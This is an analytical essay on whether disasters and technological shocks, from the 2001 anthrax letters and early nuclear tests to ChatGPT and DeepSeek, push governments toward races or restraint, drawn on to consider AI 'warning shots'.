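These events seem least likely to meet the backlash condition. In a pandemic, doctors would want AI to help design vaccines, and governments would want it to check orders for synthetic DNA. Few people could be sure that AI had helped make the virus. The person responsible might have spread the work over several accounts and models, and the company that ran the models might have deleted the records or preferred to hide them.

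The obvious remedy after a cyberattack is a system that finds security holes before attackers do. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out most of a hacking campaign without human help. It argued that the abilities that made this possible also made Claude crucial for defence. Some people drew a similar lesson from the breach at Hugging Face in 2026. If the attacker were a hostile state, the public would probably be angry at that state rather than at the technology.

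Success in battle gives even less reason for backlash. About 80,000 American military personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to find targets. By one estimate, image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and adding language models made it five times faster again. Ukraine's General Staff says ground robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent, and a public that sees machines destroyed instead of soldiers killed is likely to ask for more machines.

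Under the framework, people might still lose patience if attacks continued and AI defences visibly failed. The framework also tends to conflate demand for existing AI with demand for more powerful models. A hospital that uses an existing model to find flaws in its network is buying more AI, but nobody has to train a more powerful model for it. Defence becomes an argument for a faster race mainly when people expect attackers to get better models too.

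### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), an expert committee could not determine where the spores came from using the scientific evidence. The committee did find that evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion (Associated Press, 2011).

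If the FBI was right, the 2001 anthrax attacks came from inside the American biodefence programme, and the main response was to enlarge that programme. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in the 2001 financial year to about $7.6 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure probably includes a one-off $2.5 billion that Congress set aside to buy vaccines and drugs, but even without it spending grew twelvefold. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which also counts military programmes, reports a rise from $1.3 billion in 2001 to $7.2 billion in 2004. It calculates that less than 2 per cent of the money after 2001 was spent on preventing attacks.

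Much of the new research needed high-containment laboratories. Biosafety level 3 laboratories handle germs that can spread through the air and kill, such as anthrax, and level 4 laboratories handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 415 level 3 laboratories on the main federal register in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. The country had seven level 4 laboratories in 2009 and was on course to have 13.

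The register behind these figures covered only laboratories that held certain listed pathogens, and some institutions counted each room as a laboratory while others counted a whole suite. The expansion had also already begun in the 1990s, when three new level 4 laboratories opened. The number of level 3 laboratories in the states' public health systems is a better sign of the shock's effect. It was 69 in 2001, 71 in 2002 and 139 in 2003.

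Congress also tightened the rules. Since 1997, laboratories had needed to register only if they sent or received the listed pathogens. A 2002 law required any laboratory that possessed or used them to register, and required the FBI to check everyone with access. The law restricted who could handle the pathogens, but it didn't limit the number of laboratories. Each agency judged its own needs, and GAO found that nobody was responsible for judging the combined risk.

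The safety objection is that every additional laboratory is another place where an accident can happen. Suppose each laboratory has a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident in a given year. With 415 laboratories, the chance of at least one accident that year is 34 per cent, and with 1,362 it is 74 per cent. To keep the total risk at 34 per cent, each laboratory would have to cut its own risk by about 70 per cent.

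The letters also suggested that more staff could mean more people able to steal or misuse a pathogen. The number of people officially approved to handle the listed germs rose from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,473 in 2007.

The government had a reason to reconsider in August 2008, when the FBI publicly accused Ivins. Its national security advisers said GAO's proposal for a single body to assess the laboratories was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". By 2010 the register had grown to 1,495 laboratories, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013). The White House science office disputed that the number of laboratories had expanded and that the risk had increased. It could have been right about the risk if safety had improved enough everywhere, but nobody had measured whether it had.

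Security did get stricter after the accusation. President Barack Obama ordered a review of the rules in 2010, and new ones followed in 2012. The government accepted that insiders were dangerous and tightened its checks on them, but the programme that employed them continued to grow.

### After COVID-19

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, but it did not produce a comparable programme to prevent the next pandemic. President Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan included $30 billion for preparedness, but Congress dropped the money during the negotiations that ended in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. A commenter on Soares's post thought that supporters within the administration had enough influence to get the money into the plan but not enough to protect it from competing interests, and that few voters had asked for it.

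Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, and the administration put $5 billion into better COVID vaccines the following year. But in August 2025 the health department under Donald Trump cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Part of the backlash from the pandemic had fallen on the technology behind some of the first successful vaccines. According to the MIRI-linked framework, countries had still done surprisingly little by 2026 to stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage for new diseases or clean the air in buildings.

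Rules on risky virus research changed slowly. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter policy for federally funded work, due to take effect a year later. The day before it took effect, Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, and stopped such funding in countries including China and Iran. In August 2025 the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said that the research was continuing "largely unfettered" worldwide.

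International agreement went no further. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty, but it did not ban gain-of-function research. Governments also postponed agreeing on how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, and the treaty could not come into force until they did. The United States had withdrawn from the negotiations and left the organisation in January 2026.

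Soares's "approximately nothing" therefore no longer describes American policy. In 2022 a commenter asked him whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within a year would change his mind. A funding suspension came two and a half years later, under a new administration whose senior officials already believed the virus had escaped from a laboratory. This fits MIRI's claim that people use a shock to do what they already wanted.

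COVID-19 is also a less clear test than Soares suggests, because scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved. Restraint took five years to follow the pandemic, but only months to follow a much smaller scare in 2014 whose cause was obvious. That summer, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. Nobody died, but in October the White House suspended new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, until December 2017. Scientists had been arguing about the research since 2011, so a proposal to suspend it was ready when the accidents happened.

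### When more defence is the right answer

Building more of a technology after a disaster can be justified. Testing a treatment for a dangerous infection requires handling the germ, and GAO accepted that research in high-containment laboratories was essential for this. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received much of the new biodefence money after 2001, and its scientists later helped to design one of the first COVID vaccines. GAO complained that nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed.

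Giving defenders good AI tools early may leave attackers with less to exploit, because defenders can fix the flaws they find. Whether this makes people safer depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems and whether attackers get the same tools. A company that sells the tools is poorly placed to judge whether they make people safer.

Several people who replied to Soares thought he had concluded too much from one case. They pointed out that the American government had paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War, prepared computers for the year 2000, and tracked asteroids before any had hit a city. One person wrote that political campaigns normally take six to ten years, with many failures on the way, and gave the example of an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win the American health programme Medicare the right to negotiate drug prices.

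A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That may be true of making superintelligence safe, but limiting the training of the largest models would be a more familiar task. The slow pace of change is a bigger problem. An eight-year campaign to lower drug prices can still do a lot of good, but an AI campaign that long may finish too late if powerful systems arrive in three years.

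*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety assumed too quickly that there would be no useful warnings. AI abilities now develop unevenly, so a system might misbehave in public before any system is capable of a catastrophe. Almost nobody is preparing for this. MIRI also wants people to prepare, but thinks they should try to halt development without waiting for a disaster.

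### Why this is not the same as a race

Unlike the claim that shocks cause races, MIRI's argument applies even without a rival, because agencies, companies and politicians can use a frightening event to get what they already wanted. The growth of American biodefence fits this argument better than it fits a race. The government feared terrorists, but no foreign state was building laboratories at a pace the United States had to match, and the expansion continued after the FBI had blamed an American.

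The two views also predict different things. If a race drives spending, spending should rise above earlier plans and change with news about the rival. If existing interests drive it, the result depends on who has a proposal ready and enough power to get it adopted. Biodefence spending rose far above its earlier level, while preparedness funding after COVID-19 fell well short of what Biden had proposed.

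One person at MIRI guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85 per cent chance of having no major effect on the danger from AI, a 12 per cent chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3 per cent chance of making it a lot better, but called these numbers very unreliable. A warning shot might make things worse, for example, by convincing everyone that AI was powerful enough to deserve much more investment.

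An expansion that begins within one country can still turn into a race through the security dilemma. Research on how anthrax spreads can help develop both treatments and weapons, so a foreign government may decide it needs similar laboratories.

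## The first dispute: does the event reveal a danger or a rival's lead?

One hypothesis that would reconcile the cases so far is that governments speed up when an event shows that a rival is ahead or catching up, and hold back when it shows that the technology can hurt everyone, including its owner. Sputnik fits this hypothesis. Castle Bravo fits only after a delay, because testing increased for more than four years before governments held back. The anthrax letters don't fit, because they pointed to a danger inside American laboratories and the government responded by building more of these laboratories.

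Six more events provide a harder test of the hypothesis. In each, someone demonstrated a new ability and others had to decide how to respond. The hypothesis is weakened if any of these events led to restraint, or if the sprint that supposedly followed was already under way.

### The Soviet bomb and the American reply

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Americans learned from the test that their monopoly had ended about four years earlier than expected, but nobody learned anything new about the dangers of atomic weapons.

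The United States already had the idea of a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "super". According to the Nuclear Museum, a conference in 1946 had judged it feasible, but work went slowly, mainly because scientists could not study the reaction in a laboratory. After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that made American nuclear weapons, reviewed its whole programme and asked its scientific advisers whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the super.

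The General Advisory Committee, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Its members reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and engineers could make it more powerful still by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. None of the eight members present favoured a high-priority programme to develop it.

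Six of them wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", and that the United States should promise never to build the weapon. They argued that American work on the super would not stop the Soviet Union from trying to build one, and that the United States could answer an attack about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

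Even these advisers objected to only one weapon. In the same report they asked the Commission to study new plants for making bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The five commissioners then split three to two against the super. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Harry Truman, gave evidence both of the weapon's danger and of the Soviet Union's ability to build it. Perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. A ship could deliver a bomb too large for any aircraft, which might leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union. But Soviet scientists knew the principles and could probably build a super in about the same time as the Americans.

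Gordon Dean, one of the two in the minority, wrote that giving up the weapon would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly in this field". He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and to go ahead if that failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

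Truman sided with the minority, without first making the approach to Moscow they had suggested. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued on 31 January, he said he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The wording made the decision sound routine, and at first it was fairly limited, since the order was only to find out whether the bomb was feasible. Truman left the scale and speed of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department, as the acting defence secretary William Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

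The limits did not last long. Two days after the announcement, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended the 1946 conference while passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. This was more evidence about the rival, and in March Truman approved a much more urgent programme that included preparations for production. No such programme had existed in August 1949, so this was a sprint by any reasonable baseline. On the day of his announcement, Truman had also ordered a review of American strategy in light of Soviet nuclear progress. The National Security Council's resulting paper, *NSC 68*, called for a large military build-up.

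The president therefore gave more weight to the evidence about the rival than to the evidence of danger, although the people who knew most about the danger had explained it to him in writing. But the two kinds of evidence were not equally concrete. The Soviet bomb had already exploded, while the harm from a hydrogen bomb was still a calculation, and the Castle Bravo test had not yet exposed anyone to fallout.

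The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concluded a quarter of a century later that the advisers had been basically correct. The test dates partly support him. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955, so the Americans had more time than they feared. But the Soviet Union had started a high-priority programme at about the same time as Truman. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The advisers were probably right that the United States could safely wait, but this would probably not have persuaded the Soviet Union to do the same.

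### China's test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 16 October 1964 China exploded its first nuclear device. A hostile power had gained an advanced new ability, so under the simple form of the hypothesis the United States should have responded by racing. Instead, the test added to the pressure for a treaty.

Washington expected China's 1964 nuclear test. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes how satellite photographs revealed the test site that summer, and how the State Department announced the coming test on 29 September to soften its effect on world opinion. Kennedy had been worried enough to support planning for a preventive strike. By the time of the test the government had decided against one, and officials had concluded in an April 1964 study that the Chinese threat was too small to justify the political damage and military risks.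 One Pentagon office disagreed and thought that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might threaten 100 million American lives.

Most officials worried less about China's bomb than about who would copy it. The State Department's position paper *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, written shortly before the test, listed Israel, India, Sweden, Japan and West Germany as countries that could already build nuclear weapons. A decision by one to build them might push the others to do the same, and the world could end up with ten or twenty nuclear powers.

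In November President Lyndon Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation. In its January 1965 report, the committee argued that China had strengthened the belief that nuclear weapons were the mark of a world leader and that a country with modest industry could acquire them. It warned that if India or Japan followed, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might too, and West Germany would be hard to hold back.

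The committee recommended seeking Soviet help to secure a worldwide treaty. It also accepted that other countries would not go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while the two superpowers kept racing. It proposed that both stop building launchers for intercontinental and anti-ballistic missiles for 18 to 24 months, then cut their strategic forces by about 30 per cent. According to the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had serious doubts about the recommendations, so the White House kept the report out of public discussion.

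The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Countries that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised not to pass theirs on. The other two nuclear powers, China and France, refused to sign and joined only in 1992. The historian Francis Gavin argues that the committee helped transform American policy and prepare the way for the treaty. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, thinks the committee laid the basis for American leadership in the negotiations.

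But the State Department paper shows that American diplomats had been trying to get the Soviets to sign such an agreement for more than a year before the test. Soviet negotiators said the only obstacle was the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of NATO ships with nuclear missiles, which they feared would give West Germany a way to get its own bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats the settlement of that dispute, between 1964 and 1966, as a separate case. China's test made both sides more eager to settle the dispute but did not settle it.

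The usual comparison with earlier plans is less reliable here because the Chinese test was widely expected. Rusk said in late 1963 that 95 per cent of the American interest in a treaty was due to China. Officials were responding to the Chinese bomb a year before it exploded, so the last plan made before the test already reflected part of its effect.

The treaty also mainly restrained countries that were behind the United States and the Soviet Union. Both were far ahead of China, and both gained if no other country joined them. They signed the treaty but did not adopt the halt in launchers that would have restrained them. In 1967 the American government announced a limited anti-missile system and justified it by citing the threat from China.

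The Chinese test that pushed the two leaders towards an agreement also gave India a strong reason to build a bomb. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and its stronger neighbour now had nuclear weapons. India had started building a plutonium plant before the test, so it already had the option of making a bomb. It refused to sign the treaty and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

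AlphaGo, a program made by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many writers describe AlphaGo's wins as China's Sputnik moment and the plan as their result.

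Much of the evidence comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and spoke anonymously to the New York Times. Quartz, AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* and a piece on the website of the think tank CNAS (2017) all rely on them. The professors had helped to shape the plan, so they were in a position to know, but these reports count as only one piece of evidence because they all draw on the same conversation.

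Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies, also says in a book extract published by the Asia Society that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik Moment" for people in Beijing's technology district. In another passage, which de Seta quotes, Lee concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

Writers also disagree about which match was the shock. The Council on Foreign Relations names Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while the South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* names Ke Jie's in 2017. The difference matters because China's AI plan came out less than two months after Ke Jie lost. The plan covered subjects from voice recognition to robots for the Arctic, and officials could hardly have drafted and approved it in that time, whereas they had sixteen months after Lee's defeat.

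Some of the policy was older than either match. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), lists earlier measures, including "Internet Plus" and a three-year programme for AI. The government launched Internet Plus in July 2015, with AI as one of its priorities. The three-year programme dates from May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol's defeat. Businesses were also already pursuing AI. By the summer of 2017, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), AI conferences were commonplace in the large cities and investors' schedules were full of meetings with chatbot companies. In his book, Kai-Fu Lee presents China's 48 per cent share of the world's AI venture funding in 2017 as a response to the government's call, but the government issued that call more than halfway through the year.

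AlphaGo probably raised the plan's priority and perhaps its ambition, but nobody has published an earlier draft that would show by how much. Public alarm seems to have mattered less than it did in 1957, since the authorities stopped Chinese websites from showing Ke Jie's match.

The Council on Foreign Relations thinks China learned from AlphaGo both that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that China was behind. The first lesson doesn't depend on the second, because a government that believed it was level with the Americans could still have decided after AlphaGo's win that AI was worth far more than it had thought. In Tan's model, this would be a rise in V, the value of the prize, which makes each side keener to go first even if neither has learned anything about the other.

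### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

The same thing happened between companies in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had moved several teams onto new AI products.

Google was not behind in research. Its scientists had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and the company had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021. The general public could use LaMDA only in a limited trial that began in August 2022. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already a success, managers were still telling staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because its reputation would suffer more if a chatbot made things up.

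ChatGPT showed Google that very large numbers of people wanted a chatbot, even one that made mistakes, and were getting it from another company. It did not show that OpenAI had better science.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. The New York Times had by then seen an internal presentation in which the company proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to create a faster route for approving products. The presentation is better evidence of a sprint than the launch date, because Google might have released something in 2023 anyway, but in the presentation it was changing a policy of caution that its managers had defended a few weeks before.

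In its haste, Google ran an advertisement for Bard that included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The error was evidence of a kind of danger, and it harmed Google itself, but Google did not withdraw the product. Microsoft had already put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. In December 2025 the roles were reversed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red after Google released a strong model, Gemini 3. He told staff to put off other projects and improve ChatGPT.

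### DeepSeek and a sprint already under way

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It seemed nearly as good as the best American reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and had apparently taken far less computing power to make. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) attributes this to fears that efficient models would need fewer chips. Within days Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI.

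The phrase "Sputnik moment" was in use before the shock. David Wade, a former State Department official, applied it to DeepSeek in The Hill's *American AI has reached its Sputnik moment*. He called the Trump administration "incoming", so he was writing before 20 January, and probably about a preview of the model that DeepSeek had shown in November 2024.

The best-known American programmes were older too. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years, on 21 January, one day after R1's release and six days before the market fell. Construction at the first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the day R1 appeared, as he had promised during the campaign. On 23 January he ordered his officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days.

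Officials published the plan on 23 July under the title *Winning the Race*. They wrote it after the shock, so DeepSeek could have influenced it, but most of it, including lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres, was already Trump's policy. DeepSeek more plausibly influenced the plan's support for open American models, which anyone can download, because its own model was open and had spread quickly.

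On 27 January Altman praised R1 and explicitly promised to speed up, saying OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later the company released a reasoning model, o3-mini. But it had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the model arrived on time rather than early.

R1 could also have slowed the building of data centres, since it suggested that a good model needed fewer chips. Liu and Widder find that neither government drew this conclusion. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to produce energy and build quickly. The American sprint was already under way, and the shock gave its supporters another argument for continuing it.

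American chip policy has not reflected a steady fear of China's progress. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia designed so it could legally sell it in China. A congressional committee accused Nvidia of "skirting US export controls". In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of a similar chip, the H20, but in July it agreed to allow them again, and in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the considerably more powerful H200. A government responding mainly to evidence of a rival's lead would probably not let that rival buy better chips.

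Chinese state media have also changed their account of R1. In February 2025 the news agency Xinhua celebrated it as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of America. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published in July by the Communist Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, rejected the Sputnik comparison, complaining that it "justifies zero-sum bloc confrontation". The article presented DeepSeek's technology as meant to benefit everyone, not to outcompete anyone.

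The article is a commentary, not a government statement, and it also attacks American chip restrictions, which China has an obvious interest in ending. But R1 does differ from Sputnik in that American companies could download it, study it and offer it to their own customers, and some did so within days. A rival's advance ought to be less alarming when the rival gives it away.

### Ukraine's raid and the American drone programme

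On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, with 117 small drones smuggled close to the bases in lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials later estimated that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps ten were destroyed. Many were bombers that Russia can no longer build.

Ukraine was not America's rival, so its raid did not show that a rival was ahead of the United States. The raid showed that cheap drones could destroy very expensive aircraft. An American general could have taken that as the lesson, or concluded from it that every country that parks its bombers in the open is in danger.

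On 6 June Trump signed an order called *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*. In July the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, let junior commanders buy small drones directly and cancelled rules that had slowed such purchases. Later that year the Pentagon began a programme costing about $1 billion to buy small drones in very large numbers. These dates alone do not show that the raid caused the rush to buy drones.

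The earlier plans make this unlikely. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to put thousands of cheap autonomous systems into service within two years. On 30 April 2025, a month before the raid, Hegseth ordered the Army to equip every division with drones by the end of 2026. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with more than a billion dollars for the small-drone industry. Five days was also very little time to prepare a presidential order from nothing. The raid may have helped advance the later steps, and it probably did more for defences against drones, since it exposed a weakness that American bases share.

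The raid was also only one episode in a three-year demonstration. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call Ukraine the clearest case of a smaller war serving as a laboratory for AI weapons. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week. As drones proved effective, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous weapons and defences against them. Kempkey and colleagues think such demonstrations probably do speed up military competition in AI, but acknowledge that much of the spending may have little to do with any single demonstration. They cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that this is not an arms race, because military spending on AI has grown far more slowly than spending does in a real one.

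### How far the hypothesis holds

| Event | What it revealed | Response | What was already planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | A rival catching up sooner than expected | Urgent hydrogen bomb programme | Slow research only |
| China's test, 1964 | A new nuclear power, far behind the leaders, that others might copy | Treaty between the leaders; an Indian device in 1974 | Treaty talks; India's plutonium plant |
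| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | The value of AI, and an American lead | National plan, July 2017 | Internet Plus, with AI as a priority |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Public demand, and a rival company meeting it | Bard, and a greater tolerance of risk at Google | Limited trial of LaMDA |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | A rival close behind, with less computing power | Speeches, and an action plan that mostly kept to existing policy | Stargate; deregulation |
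| Ukraine's drone raid, 2025 | The value of cheap drones, and the weakness of air bases | Orders and money for small drones | Replicator; drones for every Army division |

The claim about rivals fits these cases better than the claim about danger. When an event showed that a competitor had caught up or got ahead, the response was never to slow down, and in 1949 and 2022 it went well beyond existing policy. But a rival's progress did not reliably predict the size of the response. R1 prompted some of the loudest comparisons to Sputnik but very little action that can be clearly separated from earlier plans, perhaps because the United States was already building as fast as it could.

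China's test means the hypothesis must account for a government's own position as well as what its rival has done. A government tries to catch up with a competitor that is level or ahead. When the newcomer is far behind, the government may prefer to stop anyone else from following, even if this means working with its main enemy. For the same reason, a breakthrough by a small AI laboratory or a third country could lead Washington and Beijing to cooperate, whereas a breakthrough by either of them would be more likely to make the other speed up.

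Events can also raise how much everyone values a technology, as AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the drone raid did. This favours a sprint even when no rival is ahead. It may also draw attention away from evidence of danger in the same event, because a system powerful enough to frighten people usually looks worth having.

The claim that evidence of danger produces restraint is much weaker. In 1950 a danger that experts had only calculated counted for less than a bomb that a rival had exploded. The visible harm from the Bravo test led to a halt only after years of campaigning, and only because negotiators found a limit that both sides could accept without falling behind. Evidence of danger seems to make restraint possible, but someone still has to propose a form of restraint that does not give a rival the lead.

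## The second dispute: does framing decide the response, or do interests?

Framing may explain why American officials treated DeepSeek's efficient model as a reason to build more data centres. People who accepted the phrase "Sputnik moment" may have thought building faster was the only sensible reply. Interests may explain it instead, since the companies and officials who already wanted data centres might have found an argument for them in almost any event. A third possibility is that neither framing nor lobbying mattered much, because China was close behind and any American government would have hurried.

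If framing decides the response, people who hope that an AI accident will lead to restraint should prepare what to say in the first few days after it. If interests decide it, they need allies with money and votes. If the rivalry itself decides it, a good explanation of the accident will achieve little unless governments also change the incentives, for example through inspection.

### How a frame leads to a remedy

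In *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, wrote that people who frame an event define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In his example, Americans who saw a foreign civil war through the Cold War frame blamed communist rebels for it, judged the rebels to be aggressors, and favoured American support for the other side. Anyone who accepted the cause and the judgement could largely infer the remedy.

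In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon had already described how a remedy gets attached to an event. He interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport, and found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. "Policy entrepreneurs" keep a favourite proposal ready, sometimes for years, and present it as the answer to whatever problem is getting attention. Supporters of federal education funding did this after Sputnik by relabelling it as defence.

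Some events are easier to use in this way than others. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful. The public and policymakers learn about them at the same time, so officials have little time to agree on an explanation before others offer their own. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade, but it passed a law within eighteen months of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilling oil along the coast of Alaska in March 1989. Few people could see oil on the beaches as a reason for fewer rules. Three Mile Island was easier to dispute, since opponents of nuclear power could point to the melted core and supporters to how little radiation had escaped.

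In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the most extreme kind of framing, which they called "securitization". It means declaring an issue a matter of survival to justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency spending. The declaration works only if the audience accepts it.

With AI, a leader could declare either the rival or the technology a threat to survival. A crash programme looks justified if China threatens the nation's survival, and an emergency halt looks justified if AI threatens humanity's. Securitization would therefore make the response to a warning shot more drastic in either case, but we can't use the theory to predict which threat a leader will choose.

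### One accident, two frames

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that controls the chemicals at waterworks. After an update, the agent misreads a faulty sensor and puts far too much chlorine into the water of three cities. Six people die. Investigators find that the company cut its safety testing from six weeks to two because a company in Shanghai was about to release a similar product.

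| | A shared safety failure | A rival about to exploit our hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Companies are giving AI agents control of vital services without proper tests | The country could lose its lead in a technology that its utilities and armed forces will need |
| Cause | Pressure to release before a competitor | An immature product, and too little investment in better ones |
| Judgement | Cutting the tests was reckless | Stopping now would be irresponsible |
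| Remedy | Withdraw such agents until they pass a common test, and tell Shanghai about the flaw | Pay for better agents, override state rules that slow developers, and keep the flaw secret |

Both columns are consistent with the facts. People who accept the first frame could cite the competition from Shanghai to explain why six people died, and people who accept the second could cite it to explain why America must not stop.

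New facts could make one of the frames harder to defend. If investigators found the same flaw in the Shanghai product, both countries would have something to fix. If they found that Chinese hackers had damaged the sensor, few Americans would still call the incident a shared failure. People have the most freedom to choose a frame in the first days, before investigators report.

Each remedy also needs someone with a proposal ready. If water regulators have already drafted a test for AI agents, the first frame could lead to a rule within months. If they have no draft but senators have a bill to override state AI laws, the second frame has a practical advantage, even if most voters prefer the first.

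### Who supplies the race frame

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if there was no race, because it could push aside careful thought about safety and help to start a real one. They wanted people to describe AI in ways that would encourage countries to cooperate.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the chips are down*, a paper on technology companies' role in the US-China race. One of the four also described their argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article traces the history of the race story through advertisements, essays, congressional testimony and government reports, and notes what the people telling it wanted from Washington.

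American fears of losing an AI race date from China's AI plan of 2017. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over misuse of users' data. He warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government and had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square. China had published its plan in the meantime, but Facebook had also come under threat of regulation at home.

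Palantir and Scale AI, two defence companies, used the story of a race with China to urge the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. They clearly gained from the story, but this does not show that it caused the increase. AI also became much more capable in those years, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave many armed forces a reason to spend more.

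Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This resembles Kingdon's account of how policy entrepreneurs work.

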